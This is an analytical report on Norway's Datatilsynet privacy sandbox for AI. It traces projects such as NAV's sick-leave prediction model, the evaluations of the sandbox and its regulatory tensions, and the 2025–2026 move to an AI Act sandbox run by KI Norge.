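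Secure Practice, an information security company, planned a service that would profile employees by the cyber security risk they posed and train them accordingly. An employer could misuse such profiles, for instance when deciding whom to promote. The project therefore examined whether the company could define its own legal role to limit the employer's access to the data, and what employees needed to know. Slides published by Digdir, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, also list the impact assessment and the legal basis as issues. The project considered relying on legitimate interest, which allows an organisation to use data it needs for its own purposes unless the interests of the people concerned weigh more heavily. The Working Environment Act and the rules on employers' access to email also applied.

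AVT, whose Norwegian name means "activity data for assessment and adaptation", came from KS, the association of Norwegian municipalities and counties. Its partners were SLATE, a centre for learning technology at the University of Bergen, and the City of Oslo's Education Agency. They wanted to combine the data pupils generate in different digital learning tools so that teachers could assess each pupil better and adapt their teaching. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* describes the central question as how schools can do this while ensuring good privacy for pupils. The work focused on legal basis and transparency.

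NAV, the state's labour and welfare administration, wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. By law, it must consider a meeting with the employee, the employer and the doctor before the leave passes 26 weeks, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. It has to decide by week 17, so it must guess who will be back at work nine weeks later. NAV believed it was calling too many unnecessary meetings.

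Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022) describes the proposed tool. A model trained on earlier cases would estimate how long an employee's sick leave would last and show a NAV adviser three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one. The adviser would see whether the employee and the employer thought a meeting was necessary, then decide whether to hold one. NAV wanted to automate this decision completely in the longer term.

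NAV asked whether it had a legal basis for using the model on current cases and, as a separate question, for training it on the records of many people who were no longer on sick leave. Those records included diagnoses, earlier absences and doctors' free-text notes. On fairness, NAV wanted to know how to detect discrimination by the model. It also asked what would count as a meaningful explanation to advisers and to people on sick leave.

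### NAV's application against the criteria

Datatilsynet's annual report gives no separate reasons for choosing NAV, so NAV is only an example here of how the criteria work. Two of the criteria are simple to apply, because the tool used machine learning and NAV is a Norwegian state agency under Datatilsynet's supervision.

The benefit to society is plausible but depends on NAV's untested belief that some meetings were needless. If NAV was right, employers, doctors and advisers would save time, and NAV could concentrate on people who needed more help. If the model wrongly predicted a quick recovery, though, someone might miss a meeting that would have helped them back to work. That person could still demand one, but as Datatilsynet later noted, not everyone on sick leave has the energy to do so.

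It is less obvious whether NAV could gain from taking part. NAV arrived with an almost finished tool and thorough legal assessments, so Datatilsynet expected to check existing work more than to develop something new. A small company without lawyers might have learned more. But NAV had already dealt with the basic questions and could go straight to the difficult ones, which many participants in the ICO's pilot had been unable to do.

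The strongest reason to include NAV was that many other public agencies face the same doubt about training models on the records they hold. NAV was also a large public body, which balanced the two companies in the group.

The criteria did not cover whether advice could remove the applicant's obstacle. Advice could not remove NAV's obstacle, for example, if existing law gave it no basis for training a model on old cases.

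## How the founding choices held up, 2021 to 2026

The sandbox's advice did not remove NAV's legal obstacle. In its exit report of January 2022, Datatilsynet concluded that NAV could lawfully use its model to support advisers' decisions about meetings, but that NAV's legal basis for training the model was doubtful.

A public authority may use personal data that it needs to exercise its powers, and health data that it needs for its duties under social security law. In both cases, the GDPR requires support in national law. The national provision need not mention the exact use, but it must be clear enough for people to foresee what the authority will do with their data. It should be clearer for more intrusive uses. NAV relied mainly on its duty to hold the meeting unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary, and on its general power to collect information.

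Datatilsynet applied this test separately to use and to training. NAV had judged using the model on current cases to be necessary and proportionate, and Datatilsynet accepted that this could be lawful. But it thought that provisions about deciding on one person's meeting did not, in their ordinary meaning, cover training on large numbers of past cases. Using the model would be lawful only if developing it was, so the doubt about training extended to its use.

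Paul and Åm write that Datatilsynet concluded NAV had no sufficient legal basis, which is slightly stronger than Datatilsynet's own wording. NAV could formally have gone ahead, since the advice was not binding. But Datatilsynet also wrote that NAV would need clear legislation to develop the model further, and a state agency could hardly have ignored that publicly.

NAV got a more usable answer on whether it could fully automate the decision. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Anyone NAV calls to a meeting must attend and could, at worst, lose sickness benefit for staying away, so Datatilsynet thought the restriction might apply. A decision not to call a meeting might fall outside it if the person had a real chance to ask for one. NAV would have to work out whether it could automate only the decisions not to call a meeting.

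The schools project, AVT, ran into a similar problem. According to Paul and Åm, two of its workshops dealt with legal basis. The partners discussed whether schools could analyse pupils' data because they had a legal obligation to do so, or only because the analysis served a task in the public interest. Datatilsynet favoured the second, which Paul and Åm describe as the stricter ground. Schools must give each pupil a good education, but it was not evident that this required a data-heavy system tracking pupils' performance. A task in the public interest also needs support in national law, and Datatilsynet found the existing support inadequate. It advised the partners to use a pending revision of the Education Act to get a sufficient basis for training their model.

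Later projects had the same difficulty. Simplifai, a company whose software sorts and archives public bodies' email, learned that a legal basis for archiving with AI did not necessarily allow the software to keep learning from the emails. The Norwegian Police University College wanted to train PrevBot, a tool for detecting the grooming of children in online chats, on past criminal cases and live chats. Datatilsynet found no sufficient legal basis for using either. It had already concluded in the NAV report that the laws under which public bodies hold personal data are seldom written to allow machine learning.

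### What happened after the advice

Datatilsynet could recommend new laws but not pass them. One official told Paul and Åm that when a legal barrier held up innovation, the agency would raise the issue, for example by pressing the Ministry for a change. As far as the two researchers could establish, the NAV recommendation had produced no results, which surprised officials given NAV's size and political influence. Paul and Åm do not report whether the revised Education Act gave AVT what it needed.

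Stenstadvold and colleagues heard of some smaller results. One participant said it could itself take responsibility for the rule change it needed, and another said its project had led Datatilsynet to comment on a regulation. Stenstadvold and colleagues recommended that Datatilsynet consider how to follow up needs for rule changes during and after projects.

An exemption might have let NAV test its belief that many meetings were unnecessary, which a legal analysis could not do. But NAV would have had to use the health records of people who had no reason to expect it, before any public debate about whether it should. Datatilsynet argued that legislation, with its hearings and inquiries, would give such systems democratic backing. That is a good reason not to let a regulator and an applicant settle the matter themselves, but the applicant must then wait for a legislature that may have other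 priorities.

Guidance was more useful where the law left organisations room to act. The hospital trust Helse Bergen arrived with a finished system for predicting which patients would be readmitted, and the project could concentrate on how to run it responsibly. One participant told the evaluators that it now understood its risks and responsibilities well enough to launch its product and approach customers. Advice could also help an organisation decide against a product. The university NTNU gave 15 employees access to Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, which could read every document and email they could. This might expose health data to the assistant, for example in a student's email asking for special exam arrangements. NTNU decided not to deploy the assistant fully.

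### Helping many by helping one

An official told Paul and Åm that the purpose of the sandbox was "helping many by helping one". Staff told Stenstadvold and colleagues that if the lessons did not spread, Datatilsynet would in practice just be offering free consultancy.

The evaluation, which Agenda Kaupang completed in May 2023, is the main evidence on whether they spread. It is based on documents and 25 interviews or conversations: 13 with outside experts and representatives of other organisations, six with participants, four with ministry representatives and two with Datatilsynet's staff and managers.

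Participants were very positive about the sandbox. They valued having a critical partner who questioned their assumptions, and several said that Datatilsynet's assessments carried more weight than other legal advice. Some thought that lawyers could have done part of the work. The evaluators considered it unlikely that participants could have got the same benefits elsewhere, partly because the sandbox put them in touch with other projects. This judgement is credible, but it rests largely on the accounts of organisations that Datatilsynet had helped for free and still supervised. Datatilsynet also commissioned the evaluation, although the evaluators did criticise the authority.

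Participants in the first round found that Datatilsynet had no finished method and was learning as it went. It also took too long to approve exit reports. Several participants wanted more technical expertise, and staff agreed that technology should have had more attention. Staff tended to assume that a project could not succeed until its legal questions were settled, so they could overlook technical ways around a legal problem. The evaluators mention federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Datatilsynet could not match the participants who had strong technical skills or adequately advise those who lacked them.

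The evidence of wider benefit is much weaker. Datatilsynet produced a lot of material, and its sandbox newsletter grew from 115 recipients in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023. Its podcast usually had between 600 and 800 listeners. But several experts thought the material mainly reached *menigheten* ("the congregation"), people who already kept up with privacy law. They saw too little contact with universities, developers and large technology companies. Some exit reports gave developers solid advice, but others were superficial, and few referred to earlier decisions or to guidance from other authorities.

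Datatilsynet had begun to address this. In January 2023 it published a report on transparency that drew on three projects. It also developed an online course on legal basis with the organisation Digital Norway, because the subject kept coming up in applications. The course may have served most of those applicants better than a place in the sandbox, as it could reach any number of them.

Nobody knew how many organisations had changed a system because of an exit report. Datatilsynet did little to analyse who used its material, and the evaluators spoke to only one informant from an organisation that could have taken part but had not. They did not study cost-effectiveness either. The ministries had provided NOK 21.2 million for 2020 to 2022, and Datatilsynet used it to complete ten projects, at about NOK 2.1 million each including preparation and publicity. That is a lot to spend on advising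 ten organisations, though it could be good value if each report helped dozens more.

### Fewer applications

Interest in taking part fell in every round up to the evaluation.

| Deadline | Applications | Private | Public | Admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| September 2021 | 21 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| March 2022 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| February 2023 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

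Datatilsynet attributed the drop in applications in 2022 to publicising the call less widely and being more specific about the projects it wanted. It again cited less active marketing in 2023. The evaluators agreed that publicity mattered. They did not think the decline was necessarily a problem, since a few well-focused applications can be worth more than many poor ones, but they warned that it would make it harder to find a broad range of participants.

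Both explanations are reasonable, and sharper criteria would have put off applicants who only wanted help with their legal basis. But the figures would look much the same if organisations had decided that non-binding advice and a public report were not worth months of work. One participant told the evaluators that larger companies could be wary of talking to Datatilsynet at all.

### Watchdog and partner

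The most critical study of Datatilsynet's double role is Paul and Åm's article of December 2025. They read the project plans and exit reports published up to February 2025, along with annual reports and seminar transcripts. They interviewed three officials, but no participants or people whose data the systems would use, so their study is strongest on how Datatilsynet understood its own work.

Officials said the sandbox changed how they worked. Before, they had kept some distance from those who asked for guidance and had tended to answer yes or no, but in the sandbox they looked for solutions with participants. Paul and Åm see a conflict when a regulator that enforces privacy law starts to treat parts of it as obstacles to innovation, as in the NAV case. They add that staff who get used to dialogue may lose some critical distance, and that the need for trust may tempt them to tone down their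 concerns in public.

Datatilsynet doubted that NAV had a legal basis for training a model on the kind of records its project used. NAV had presumably already done such training, because its tool was almost ready when it entered the sandbox. In its conclusion on the legal basis, Datatilsynet recommended legislation but did not address the work already done. This fits its stated intention not to take corrective measures while a project was in the sandbox, but an ordinary inspection might have started with that earlier work.

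The two roles also competed for staff. Datatilsynet had 68 employees in 2023, when it took on more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. One official said that sandbox work meant leaving some enforcement undone, even with earmarked money. On the lack of follow-up, another said, "when we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project". A third thought a later enforcement action was fairly unlikely because the authority had so little capacity for inspections.

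Paul and Åm also found that the sandbox's projects leaned towards the public sector. Of the 16 projects completed by the end of 2024, nine explicitly concerned public services or administration and four more touched on them. Officials said this was unintended. Paul and Åm attribute it to the advantage that Norway's large public bodies have as applicants, because they have the staff and experience to bring mature projects.

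The evaluation's figures suggest that Datatilsynet's choices also tilted the sandbox towards the public sector. In the first four rounds, private applicants outnumbered public ones by 41 to 22. In the third, with eight private and three public applicants, Datatilsynet chose a public hospital, a publicly owned transport company and one private firm. The comparison is imprecise because Paul and Åm classify applicants by the sector in which their system would be used, so a private company that sells to public bodies could count as public. The tilt can be defended, since people can rarely avoid dealing with the welfare administration or the police. But Datatilsynet had promised a broad mix that included start-ups, and never announced a preference for the public sector.

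This is part of a wider complaint about how Datatilsynet judged public value. Officials told Paul and Åm that they rejected projects that were clearly illegal or lacked considerable value to society, but would not give details of them. Outsiders therefore could not check how Datatilsynet decided which uses of AI deserved public help.

The officials answered much of this. They saw guidance and enforcement as complementary, because staff who have followed a project know what to ask on an inspection, but they gave no example of this. They stressed that the advice was not binding and that participants could still face enforcement. They also pointed to their openness. Applicants must accept publication, and Datatilsynet discussed its doubts about PrevBot in a public webinar. They said nothing "horrific" had come up in the projects, partly because most were at an early stage.

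The published advice gives little sign that Datatilsynet had become too friendly to participants. Datatilsynet told a state agency, a schools project and a police college that they lacked an adequate or clear legal basis for their plans. Publishing exit reports does less to answer the complaint about selection, because the reports cover only the projects that were admitted.

### Permanent funding and a wider scope

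The sandbox began as a two-year trial. In its budget bill for 2023, the government proposed to make it permanent, and the allocation letter of 6 January 2023 provided the money. Most of the original ministries continued to contribute. Datatilsynet could also accept projects that did not involve AI, because the letter covered privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general.

The ICO, by contrast, had narrowed its subjects after its pilot. Stenstadvold and colleagues suggested that Datatilsynet, too, consider priority areas. In practice, Datatilsynet kept a strong focus on AI and in 2024 gave priority to generative AI, with projects from NTNU, the Directorate of Health and Juridisk ABC, which was testing a tool for legal advice.

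### A second sandbox under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Norway is outside the EU but plans to adopt the act through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. Datatilsynet had run an AI sandbox for over four years, but the government placed the new one outside the agency.

The ministry then responsible for Datatilsynet, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, set out the decision in a letter of 27 June 2025, *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025). The new sandbox would belong to KI Norge ("AI Norway"), a unit in the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, Digdir. The communications authority, Nkom, would coordinate supervision of the AI Act. Datatilsynet would take part in projects that used personal data and supervise that use. The three agencies had to propose a joint structure by November 2025. A parallel letter to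 Digdir, *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), set a deadline of August 2026 for KI Norge to be operating.

The ministry did not explain its choice of Digdir in either letter. One likely reason is that the AI Act also covers health, safety and fundamental rights other than privacy, most of which lie outside Datatilsynet's mandate. The 2020 strategy had rejected a single sandbox for all AI for much the same reason. The arrangement also partly separates encouraging the use of AI, which is KI Norge's intended role, from supervising it, which falls to Nkom and Datatilsynet. The stated aim is more commercial than that of the privacy sandbox. In Regjeringen.no's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, named increased competitiveness as the goal.

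KI Norge opened in June 2026 under Hans Christian Holte, a former head of NAV (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Slik blir KI Norge*). The government had sent out a draft law in summer 2025 and planned for it to take effect in late summer 2026, but it was delayed. In August 2026, Tung said the government would consult that autumn on changes following from the EU's simplification of the AI Act, and hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. Progress also depended on negotiations with the EU about bringing the act into the EEA agreement, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). Torgeir Micaelsen had succeeded Tung by October, when Funderud's *Nye KI-regler* (2026) still described the act's bans as coming soon. In December 2026, the AI Act sandbox has a host and a division of labour, but Norway has not yet passed the law it needs, and KI Norge can run at most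 a pilot.

The EU has also given member states more time, until 2 August 2027 instead of August 2026. The new deadline appears in the preamble to the detailed sandbox rules that the European Commission adopted on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487 av 10. november 2026* (2026) reproduces the preamble.

The new model departs from several of Datatilsynet's founding choices. The most important change for a project like NAV's concerns training data. In *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, a set of slides from Digdir, Schultz lists as one reason to take part that participants may use personal data to develop and test certain systems, including some that would improve public services or make them more efficient. NAV's tool might fit that description. If so, the AI Act could permit some of what Datatilsynet had no power to allow, though permission to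 develop a system would not by itself settle whether NAV could use it afterwards.

Leaving the sandbox will still not count as approval, but the authorities that assess products should take the exit report into account and may work faster because of it. Small companies that meet the criteria get priority. Rejected applicants can appeal, and the authority must give reasons for its decision, which answers part of Paul and Åm's complaint about undisclosed judgements. It is less certain that results will be published, because the Commission wants them to spread widely but also requires authorities to respect confidentiality, and the officials whom Paul and Åm interviewed expected the European sandboxes to be more secretive than their own.

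Datatilsynet's sandbox can stay open because the Commission's rules allow sandboxes that deal with other laws. In its 2025 letters, the ministry mentions the privacy sandbox as an existing scheme alongside the new one. An organisation with both privacy and product safety questions may therefore need to know which sandbox to approach, and the ministry asked the three agencies to agree on how to divide the guidance.

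The government has proposed NOK 45.1 million for 2027 for KI Norge, whose work goes well beyond the sandbox. In *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, Ruud (2026) writes that he can see what the money is for but finds it harder to understand what it should improve in Norway.
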